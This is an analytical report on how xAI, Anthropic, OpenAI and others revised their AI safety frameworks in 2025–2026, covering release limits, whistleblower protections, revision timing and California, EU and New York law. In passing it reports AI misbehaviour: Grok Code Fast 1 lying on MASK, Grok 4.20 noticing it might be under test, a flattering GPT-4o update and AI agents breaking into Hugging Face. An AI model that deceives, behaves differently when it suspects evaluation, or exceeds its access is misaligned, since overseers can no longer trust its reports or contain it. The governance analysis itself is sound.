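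xAI also promised a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The earlier versions had no schedule for this. Between full assessments, it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, for example, or after a serious incident. A year is a long time for a company that published cards for seven models between August 2025 and August 2026. But another passage makes evaluation a condition of every public release, so the yearly assessment is an extra check and not the only one. xAI promises to document the results but not to publish them.

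Other changes make the rules cover more. The old limits applied only to deployment, but xAI now says it will proceed with developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. It removed the clause that let the benefits of a release outweigh a bad test result, a loophole it could have used for Grok Code Fast 1. To prevent cyberattacks, the June version adds filters, monitoring and training against jailbreaks to the basic refusal policy xAI relied on in December. xAI also acknowledges that today's best models can give attackers meaningful help.

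The security section now covers more threats, but it is vaguer. xAI used to claim that its protections were sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models, which AI Lab Watch didn't find credible. xAI now promises to keep a documented security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and to review it every year. The new list of threats is more realistic, but having a goal is a weaker claim than having sufficient protection.

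By Zhu's count, just over half of the material changes in this revision were weakenings. A reader who cares most about whether xAI has a complete process could still reasonably prefer the June version because it requires more steps than the December one, though it gives outsiders fewer results to compare with a standard.

### Whether the numbers had gone stale

Fixed limits become outdated when models become too capable for the tests behind them, as Astra did for ExploitBench. A developer can also train a model to do well on the chosen test without making it safer. Models may also detect that they are being tested. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be in a test about 9% of the time, and it could have detected this more often without mentioning it.

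These are good reasons to revise a limit, but weaker ones to stop publishing limits altogether. The December version already allowed xAI to change its list of tests. The reasons also apply much better to MASK than to the limit on restricted queries, which covered safeguards rather than ability. The test questions would need updating, but answering 1 in 20 dangerous questions doesn't become more acceptable as models improve. The limit should probably get stricter, because each answer from a more capable model is likely to be more useful to an attacker.

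xAI also doesn't seem to have removed the limits because a model was about to fail them. Grok 4.5 lied on fewer than 1% of the regraded MASK questions. With its safeguards on, it refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries in xAI's newer tests, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. If those queries are about as hard as the old ones, both models would have met the 1 in 20 limit. xAI could have set a 5% limit on both lying and answering dangerous queries, and passed. That makes the removal harder to justify, since keeping the numbers would have constrained the company very little at the time.

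The limit on restricted queries measured something important, but outsiders couldn't check it. They could check the MASK limit and use it to hold xAI to its word, although it measured something only loosely related to the danger. When Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% on MASK, anyone could see from the framework that xAI had released a model above its own limit. With that limit gone, if a future Grok model lies on 60% of the original MASK questions, critics can still publish the score, but they won't be able to show that xAI broke a rule.

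## Whistleblower protection and anonymous reporting

Outsiders knew that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed xAI's honesty limit because xAI published the score. Most of the work a framework describes happens in private and leaves no public evidence. Staff can see whether a team tested the final model or an older version, and whether a manager pushed for a lower risk rating, but outsiders usually find out only if someone tells them.

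In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told reporters that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said OpenAI ran tests on earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. The case appears in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

### Four protections

Companies often use the word "whistleblowing" for four different protections, and a framework can offer one without the others.

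An anonymous internal channel lets employees report a problem to the company without giving their names. It works best for facts that many people know. If only three people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it. Software makes guessing easier. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, then gave it news articles to work out who could have leaked the information in them. A company could use the same method on an anonymous internal report.

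A ban on retaliation protects people whose names the company knows. A way to report to the board matters when the report is about a senior executive, who might otherwise receive it. Freedom to report to the government or speak publicly matters when the company's leaders already know about the problem and have decided to carry on.

The table shows what xAI and Anthropic promised before and after their 2026 rewrites.

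| Protection | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, for breaches of the framework | Not promised to staff | Yes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with a choice of recipients |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, through a separate policy | Yes |
| Route to the board | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus quarterly updates to the board on all reports |
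| Freedom to go outside | To government agencies, about imminent threats | Not mentioned | No non-disparagement terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly | Unchanged |

### What xAI removed

In August 2025, xAI wrote in its framework that it "will allow" employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. In December it changed "will allow" to "allow", which suggests that the channel had opened by then. In both versions, xAI also wrote that employees "have whistleblower protections enabling them to raise concerns to relevant government agencies" about imminent threats to public safety.

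xAI dropped both sentences in June 2026. The governance section now promises internal practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and doesn't mention retaliation. Anonymous channels appear only in a list of things that monitoring of released models "may include", next to feedback from users. The list closely follows one in the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI probably had customers and other outsiders in mind.

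The June version adds "employee escalation" to the ways xAI may learn of a serious incident. The December list had only testing, automated monitoring and public comments on X. This is a small improvement, but escalating a problem usually means reporting it to a manager under one's own name. The provision also applies to incidents and threats, so it may not cover an employee who knows that a team skipped a required test.

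The sentence about government agencies matters less. It described protections that employees already had, so deleting it took away no rights. It also covered only imminent threats, and a company can break its framework for months without creating one.

### What xAI told a survey

xAI's promise of anonymity was less than a year old when the company deleted it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about their whistleblowing policies for the July 2025 edition of its index, and xAI answered that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports. It gave different answers in a later round.

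| Subject | xAI's answer, July 2025 | xAI's answer, later round |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Not provided for | Allowed, with no technical measures specified |
| Starting an investigation | Needs management's approval | Needs no approval, even if it involves senior managers |
| Concerns covered | Legal violations, safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements about capabilities | Legal violations |
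| Forms of retaliation explicitly banned | Five, including dismissal and legal action | None |
| Reports to outside bodies | Protected if there is an imminent risk of serious harm or a reasonable fear of physical harm | Protected if made to a competent regulator |

According to its survey answers, xAI made it easier to report anonymously and to investigate managers, but narrowed the range of concerns its policy covers. It did not tick the option for violations of its own safety framework in either round of the survey, although its August framework promised a channel for reporting them. Perhaps xAI had a separate channel, or the people who answered the survey hadn't checked the framework. xAI keeps the policy private, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

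### Anthropic's longer clause

Anthropic's reporting clause became longer and mostly stronger. Under version 2.2, staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would update the board on substantial cases and overall trends. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised staff more than one possible recipient for their reports, including an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. These changes make it harder for one executive to suppress a report.

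The reporting clause in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is weaker than the one in version 2.2 in one respect. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "periodically release information on internal reports" of possible breaches. In the newer clause, it says only that it "may provide public notice" of a breach that it has confirmed and that creates a material safety risk. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public log of policy updates contained no figures on staff reports, though the company may have published them elsewhere.

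Anthropic gives the details in a companion document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, published in December 2025. AIWI found that staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use it. The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published at the time.

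Anthropic released a revised version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because someone who is unsure whether a rule applies may not want to make a formal accusation. Anthropic kept its main promises in the framework and expanded the details elsewhere, whereas xAI deleted its promises and didn't point to another document.

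Anthropic employees have a better channel for reporting breaches, but fewer things now count as breaches. For example, training a powerful model without adequate safeguards would have clearly breached version 1.0 of the company's framework, but it may not breach version 3.4, in which Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

### Other developers

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In the survey, it said the policy covers violations of its safety framework, lets staff report to the board, and has technical protections for anonymity. It set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Google DeepMind was the only company to report full deadlines: seven days to acknowledge a report, 30 to give an update and 90 to reach an outcome. Staff may go to regulators if it misses them. But Google has published only its general code of conduct,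 not its more specific policies, so outsiders can't check most of this.

Both companies claimed the highest level of protection for staff who take a concern to outside parties, which the question described as groups such as regulators, journalists and civil-society organizations. But both said that their employment agreements contain clauses that can limit public disclosure. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects reports to agencies that enforce the law. These answers are strong evidence that staff are allowed to go to a regulator, but only weak evidence that they are allowed to go to a newspaper. Anthropic answered that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

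Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in both rounds. Meta has no published answers in either round. All the answers are self-reported, and a policy can look excellent on a form even if staff are afraid to use it.

Microsoft says in its 2025 framework that employees can raise concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose, and with protection from retaliation. G42 promises in its framework to create a way for employees to report possible breaches anonymously.

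### A lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024 and later led its work on research tools, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him for pressing xAI on safety.

According to the complaint, Kim warned several times from January 2025 that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests of biological risk and more training for Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and fired him on 15 September, the week he planned to present his work on Grok's biases to the company's leaders. He doesn't blame Elon Musk, who he says expected proper safety testing.

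These are one side's claims, and no court appears to have ruled on them. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Kim sued three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most damage. He had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety, so his interest in the subject is professional as well as personal.

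Kim alleges that, for the August 2025 release of "Grok Code 1" (apparently Grok Code Fast 1), Ba misrepresented the model to avoid safety tests required by EU rules, and that Musk had to intervene. xAI's model card doesn't mention any of this, so if it is true, only an insider could have revealed it.

Kim might have benefited from a way to report concerns that bypassed his supervisor. But in the July 2025 survey, xAI said that its human resources department oversaw whistleblowing and that managers had to approve an investigation before it could start. Anonymity would not have helped Kim much, because he had complained openly for months.

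xAI's promise not to retaliate had been public for less than four weeks when Ba fired Kim. It might not have covered him anyway. It applied to anonymous reports that xAI was breaking its framework, and Kim mostly complained, under his own name, that xAI needed more safeguards.

### What the law protects

Kim's main claim relies on an older California law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. His lawyers connect his warnings to rules on weapons, consumer protection and discrimination, probably because an employee who says only that a model is dangerous may not be reporting anything illegal.

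SB 53, California's frontier AI law, partly closes this gap. It took effect in January 2026, too late to protect Kim. It protects staff who report a developer's activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the activities break no law. It also protects staff who report that the developer has violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

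Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and normally share reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting a problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

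These rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds research tools and notices a skipped test may not. The older law might still protect that engineer for reporting that the company is breaking SB 53.

European law covers more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects former staff, contractors and people who help a whistleblower, as well as current staff. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and respond within three months. From August 2026, the AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the act. Each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports, but the EU's AI Office has its own anonymous reporting tool.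 The directive may be of little use to staff in California, where xAI has its headquarters.

The EU's Code of Practice adds a softer expectation for its signatories, including xAI. Among the signs of a healthy risk culture, it lists telling workers about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about serious risks.

The biggest difference is that SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to journalists, while the EU directive does in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. Yet the press was the main way a concern became public in most of the 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI classed 16 of them as AI safety concerns, but it uses that label loosely, since the 16 include delays in building OpenAI's data centres.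 It's impossible to tell from these cases how often staff try internal channels first, because concerns that companies resolve privately don't reach the press.

### Whether xAI's deletion matters

The deletion changes little for employees covered by SB 53. The law still requires xAI to give them an anonymous reporting channel and prohibits retaliation against them, and it is far more detailed than the deleted sentence.

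When xAI removed its promise not to punish anonymous reporting in June 2026, employees outside its safety team may have lost protection. The promise covered all xAI employees, whatever their job and wherever they worked. It may also have been enforceable from January 2026 until its removal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so punishing any employee for an anonymous report could have counted as a violation. An engineer outside the safety team now has to work out which law applies, and many people would stay silent rather than hire a lawyer to find out.

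The deletion is therefore a weakening, but a smaller one than a comparison of the two texts suggests. It is also hard to justify as a correction, because nothing in the old sentence had become outdated. xAI has to run an anonymous channel anyway, so opening it to all employees would take little extra work. The most innocent explanation is that whoever rewrote the framework around the Code of Practice left out anything the code didn't require. xAI could support that explanation by publishing its internal whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI has done. If the policy still lets every employee report a breach anonymously, the company removed only the public promise.

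## Whether revisions come before releases or incidents

xAI dropped its promises to staff on 30 June 2026, and its model card for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July. Critics often take a short gap like this as a sign that the developer changed a rule to let a model through. That may sometimes be true, but developers release models so often that many revisions will come shortly before a launch by chance. It is more revealing to ask whether the new model would have broken the old rule.

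### Twelve revisions and the releases that followed

The revision dates below come from Zhu and from Anthropic's log of policy updates. For xAI's models, the table uses the dates on the model cards, which may be later than the releases. Where the table gives only the month of a release, the gap between the revision and the release is a range.

| Revision | Date | Major release that followed | Days between | Deadline or incident nearby |
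|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 1 | Press report of shortened safety tests, April |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 | – |
| xAI, August version | 20 Aug 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1, 26 Aug 2025 | 6 | Grok's antisemitic posts, July |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 57 | California's governor signed SB 53 a week later |
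| xAI, December version | 30 Dec 2025 | Grok 4.20, 7 Apr 2026 | 98 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January; Grok's sexualised images, around January |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 36 to 65 | – |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Up to 28 | – |
| Meta 2 | 7 Apr 2026 | Muse Spark, Apr 2026 | Up to 23 | – |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 14 | – |
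| Anthropic's compliance framework, 1.2 | 8 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 1 | – |
| xAI, June version | 30 Jun 2026 | Grok 4.5, 14 Jul 2026 | 14 | EU fines due to start on 2 August |

At least six of the twelve gaps are two weeks or shorter. The sample is not random, though, because several of these pairs drew attention for their short gaps.

### How often chance produces a short gap

Suppose a developer releases *k* models in a year and revises its framework on a random day. The probability that at least one release follows within 14 days is

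$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{14}{365}\right)^k$$

A random day has about a 4% chance of falling in the 14 days before a given release. The chance that it falls within 14 days before at least one release is 32% with ten releases a year and 62% with twenty-five. xAI published cards for seven models between August 2025 and August 2026, which gives about 24%.

The formula assumes that releases are independent of each other and equally likely on any day, and that the revision's timing is unrelated to them. It also ignores the ends of the year. Real schedules don't fit these assumptions exactly. If a developer spaced ten releases evenly, the windows wouldn't overlap and would cover 38% of the year. If it launched the ten in five same-day pairs, the probability would drop to 18%. The probability also depends on what counts as a release, because including small models and new modes makes *k* much larger.

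Critics can also be suspicious of a revision that comes just after a release, since the developer might be using it to excuse something it has already done. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the day before it published version 2 of its framework, and o3 the day after. Counting 14 days on either side of a release raises the figure for ten releases from 32% to 55%.

One-day gaps are less likely to occur by chance. A revision published on a random date would fall on the day before a release 2.7% of the time with ten releases a year, and 6.6% of the time with twenty-five. But across nineteen labelled revisions, plus the companion documents, one or two such gaps are not surprising.

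### Deadlines and launch routines

Outside deadlines cause many revisions to cluster around the same dates. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In Zhu's list, eight of the twelve developers published a framework or a new version between 3 and 17 February. Any model released later that month would have closely followed several of these publications, whatever the companies' motives. The same thing happened on a smaller scale before SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI published a new version of its framework on 30 December.

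Developers can also time a revision to a launch for ordinary reasons. A new model's safety report refers to the framework, so staff have reason to finish pending edits before the report is published.

A revision made just before a release can be routine. Anthropic revised its compliance framework on 8 June 2026, the day before it launched Fable 5, and changed the thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, the revision also updated the framework's terminology to match recent versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already revised both thresholds in that policy, on 2 April and 26 May, so the June edits probably mostly carried those changes over.

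The delay was also fairly typical. Anthropic updated the compliance framework 6 days after version 3.0 of the main policy, 13 days after version 3.3 and 16 days after version 3.4. The timing of the update one day before Fable 5's launch therefore looks like a coincidence, but this doesn't explain why version 3.3 came out two weeks before the launch.

### Claude Opus 4 and the insider rule

To apply the stronger test, a reader must show that the old text covered the new model, that the model or its safeguards would have failed its requirements, and that the failure would have had consequences. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a good first case because the company published the old and new texts and a long report on its protections.

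Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before first applying it to a model. Under version 2.1 of its policy, it had promised controls against "most insider risk", but the revision stopped requiring the standard to cover employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic then activated its ASL-3 protections with Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The company couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, so the old text would clearly have applied to Opus 4.

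It is harder to say whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed. These measures would obstruct a dishonest employee with legitimate access, so Anthropic may have met the old standard too.

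But Anthropic called the data limits "preliminary" and listed reducing exceptions to its controls as future work. It also assessed its security only against version 2.2's narrower list of threats, so the report can't show whether the same controls would have satisfied version 2.1. Version 2.1's phrase "most insider risk" is also vague.

The history of the decision doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, so it wasn't surprised by the standard. Outside auditors had also suggested important improvements to the first design of its controls. An auditor may have pointed out that Anthropic couldn't meet the insider rule in time, or staff may have read the footnote closely for the first time and realised that it committed Anthropic to more than they had intended. Either would have led to an edit shortly before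 launch.

Even if Anthropic had fallen short, it might not have had to delay Opus 4, because the old policy allowed interim measures. Outsiders could probably answer the question if they had a dated internal assessment of the company's security against version 2.1.

The case still deserves more suspicion than it would based on the chance calculation alone. The formula counts any revision before any release, but this one eased the standard Anthropic was about to apply for the first time.

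### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic launched Opus 4 without fully keeping an older promise. In version 1.0 of its policy, it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the shortfall on the day of the launch, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The promise covered both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is approaching the next level. The policy in force at the launch had thresholds but not the detailed tests. Anthropic promised that a future update would give "more information" on the safeguards required at ASL-4.

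An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, pointing out that the board must approve changes.

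Anthropic was right about the thresholds. It had also explained in the changelog for version 2.1 that it was dropping the promise to define the next level's tests, so the word "quietly" is a little unfair. However, its public page of updates described only the commitment that replaced the promise. Board approval shows that Anthropic followed its own procedure, but the company still dropped the promise before it could bind.

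So Anthropic would probably have broken the old commitment with Opus 4. It could argue that it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution and so hadn't "reached" it, but that would be a narrow reading of a promise about being prepared. The practical effect was probably small, because Anthropic tested Opus 4 and concluded that it didn't need ASL-4. Still, outsiders couldn't check that conclusion against tests the company had chosen in advance.

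Anthropic dropped this promise 52 days before the launch. A search for revisions within 14 days of a release would have missed it. The same search would have found the change to the insider rule, although nobody has shown that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

### The same test for other developers

In March 2025, by contrast, Meta narrowed its framework's scope shortly before a release. An unlabelled edit, in place by 28 March, excluded models that only match the most advanced ones, and Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Meta advertised one Llama 4 model as beating OpenAI's GPT-4o, but stronger models existed by then. Llama 4 was therefore near the old boundary and more clearly outside the new one.

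The old text would have required Meta to assess Llama 4, but not necessarily to hold it back. Meta's model card describes tests of whether Llama 4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the company seems to have done at least part of that assessment anyway. That would be a poor reason to delete the requirement, but it counts against the idea that Meta needed the change to launch.

The evidence is too limited to tell whether releasing o3 would have violated the beta version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI found that o3 was below High in all three categories that version 2 still tracked, so o3 would presumably have passed in those categories under either version. Version 2 no longer required OpenAI to rate persuasion. The beta also required tests of versions fine-tuned for misuse, and OpenAI may not have met that requirement. Anonymous accounts that month said testing had been shortened,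 but they don't establish which required tests, if any, OpenAI skipped for o3.

xAI doesn't seem to have needed either of its changes to release a model. It had already released Grok 4 when it dropped the draft limits that the model exceeded, and the next model, Grok Code Fast 1, failed a limit in the new text. Grok 4.5 would probably have met the limits that xAI removed two weeks before the date on its card.

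Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows why the first release after a revision may be the wrong one to check. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The revision may therefore have come just before a model would have crossed the threshold, but crossing it would mainly have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was already publishing reports on that risk.

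The expensive rule, which required security against state-backed hackers, applied only at the next threshold. Anthropic first said it had met its current version of that threshold more than eight months after the revision. So if version 3.0 did save Anthropic from a costly obligation, the saving probably came long after the next model release.

For the remaining April 2026 revisions, the answer depends on evidence from inside the companies. Some readers thought a doubling of researchers' productivity might cross the threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic ruled that out in version 3.1. Whether this affected Mythos Preview depends on how much the model sped up staff's work and which reading Anthropic would otherwise have used. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" would matter for Muse Spark only if the model was High before safeguards. Nobody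 can run the test on Fable 5 and the earlier compliance framework because Anthropic withdrew the older texts.

### Revisions after incidents

A public failure could lead a developer to tighten its framework or to rewrite a rule that the failure made embarrassing. xAI has had two well-known incidents that might have had either effect.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI published its next framework on 20 August, about six weeks later. But it had promised that version by May, so the missed deadline explains the date at least as well as the incident does. Around January 2026, users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries began investigations. xAI had revised its framework on 30 December, when the images were starting to attract attention, but SB 53 was also due to take effect two days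 later. Its next revision came six months after that and borrowed heavily from the EU's Code of Practice.

xAI published no explanation of any of these revisions, so nothing directly connects them to the incidents. The framework also deals mainly with catastrophic risks, and hateful posts and abusive images can do serious harm without falling within its scope. xAI could have responded to both incidents by changing Grok or its usage rules without touching the framework.

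The link between a failure and a revision is clearer when the developer describes it, as Anthropic did after its late round of tests in 2024 and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Both failures concerned something the developer's framework was supposed to govern.

Anthropic responded by giving itself more time, while OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI announced its changes in blog posts, so someone tracking only labelled revisions would conclude that the break-in had changed nothing.

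### Whether a loosened commitment has caused harm

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a specific harm to a commitment that a developer had loosened. Some incidents that seem linked to a loosened commitment fall outside what the old commitment covered.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025. Later that month, an update to GPT-4o made the model agree with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Lovely mentioned a *Rolling Stone* report that this behaviour could interact dangerously with mental illness. Continuing to track persuasion probably wouldn't have stopped the update. Although flattery can be persuasive, a model could flatter users in harmful ways without coming close to the beta's High rating for persuasion.

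The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate, because it came five months after OpenAI read its safeguards rule narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI read the rule the same way for the agents that broke in, a stricter reading might have led to stronger containment. This is speculation, and confirming it would require knowing which model ran the agents, which safeguards were active, and whether the missing ones would have stopped the attack.

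The lack of traced harm is only weak evidence that loosening is safe, because frameworks are meant to prevent rare events. If, for illustration, removing a safeguard raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, the risk would be five times higher, but the chance of three years without a catastrophe would fall only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Three uneventful years would therefore hardly help anyone tell whether the risk had risen.

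### What a study of timing would need

There seems to be no statistical study of whether developers revise their frameworks before releases or after incidents. Zhu compares revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect, but doesn't compare their dates with the dates of model releases or incidents.

Such a study would need a complete list of revisions, including altered files and companion documents, and a definition of a major release chosen before the researcher looked at the gaps between revisions and releases. It would also need the dates of legal deadlines and incidents, so that the researcher could analyse revisions with an obvious outside cause separately. The researcher could then move each developer's revision dates around the calendar at random many times, and check how often the random dates produced as many short gaps as the real ones.

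With only nineteen revisions, a moderate tendency to revise before launches could easily go undetected. If every developer released ten models a year, at least eleven of the nineteen would have to come within the 14 days before a release for the result to be significant at the 5% level. With twenty-five releases a year, at least sixteen would have to.

Comparing the timing of weakenings and strengthenings would be more informative than counting gaps. If developers revise before launches only to tidy up their documents, both kinds of change should cluster before launches about equally. If they revise so that their rules permit a release, weakenings should cluster there more, especially weakenings of rules that the next model is close to triggering. Zhu has already recorded the direction of the changes in twelve revisions, so a researcher could start by adding release dates.

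The approval dates would still be missing, and they are the most useful because a company may approve a change weeks before publishing it. The suspicious reading would be much less likely if Anthropic's board approved the insider edit before staff had the main test results for Opus 4, but hard to avoid if the board approved it after an assessment had found the company's security inadequate.

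## What the law requires when a framework changes

Regulators may soon know some approval dates that outsiders don't. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must give the AI Office each new version of its framework within five business days of confirming it. California's law gives a developer thirty days to publish a revision. Neither clearly requires the developer to list every commitment it changed.

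### California's thirty-day rule

SB 53's revision rule applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including how they update it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

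SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Many revisions fall somewhere between correcting a surname, which surely isn't material, and deleting a release limit, which surely is. For example, when Microsoft lengthened the interval between its reviews, it could argue that changing one promise in a long document didn't materially modify the framework. Zhu applies "material" to each commitment, which would catch such edits. If the law's test applies only to the document as a whole, a company could spread ten small changes over ten versions and never have to justify any of them.

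SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for what a company promises in its framework. The company has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. If it used to promise outside tests of every model and now promises only to consider them, it can comply by publishing the new text and giving a reason.

The thirty days allowed for publishing a change can also leave outsiders judging a model by a rule that no longer applies. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that fails a certain test, and a new model fails it. The company amends the rule on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the amended framework on 31 March. The law seems to allow this. The company would find it hard to hide the change completely, because it must publish a report on the model by the release date and summarise the steps it took to follow its framework.

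Under SB 53, a company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law doesn't require it to keep old versions online, so readers may have nothing to compare a new version with.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

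The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stricter about revisions. Signatories must give every update, material or not, a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, so OpenAI may well have had to assess its framework after the Hugging Face break-in. The assessment must record each time the company failed to follow its framework, and why.

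Unlike California's law, the Code also sets a standard for a framework's content. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", so a revision that fell well behind other developers' practice could breach the Code even if its changelog was perfect. But if the leading developers all drop the same promise, as several did with their promises to pause unilaterally, the standard may weaken too.

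The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, but the Code guarantees the public much less. Signatories commit only to publishing summarised versions "as necessary", according to the unofficial copy of the Code maintained by Zacherl (2025, *Code of Practice*), one of the vice-chairs who drafted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies should publish summaries when needed to reduce risks, and that models qualifying as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. A company covered by both sets of rules must therefore publish its framework under California's rules and write a changelog under Europe's, but neither clearly requires it to publish the changelog.

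### New York's version

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

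New York's rewritten act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's rule on revising frameworks almost word for word and also leaves "material modification" undefined. But it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to carry out the act, and lets that office consider further publication requirements. The office could probably require an itemised list of changes without a new law. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a similar power.

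| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Published July 2025; enforcement powers under the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Regular review | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern | Yearly |
| Revisions covered | Material modifications | All updates | Material modifications |
| Explanation required | A justification | A changelog saying how and why | A justification |
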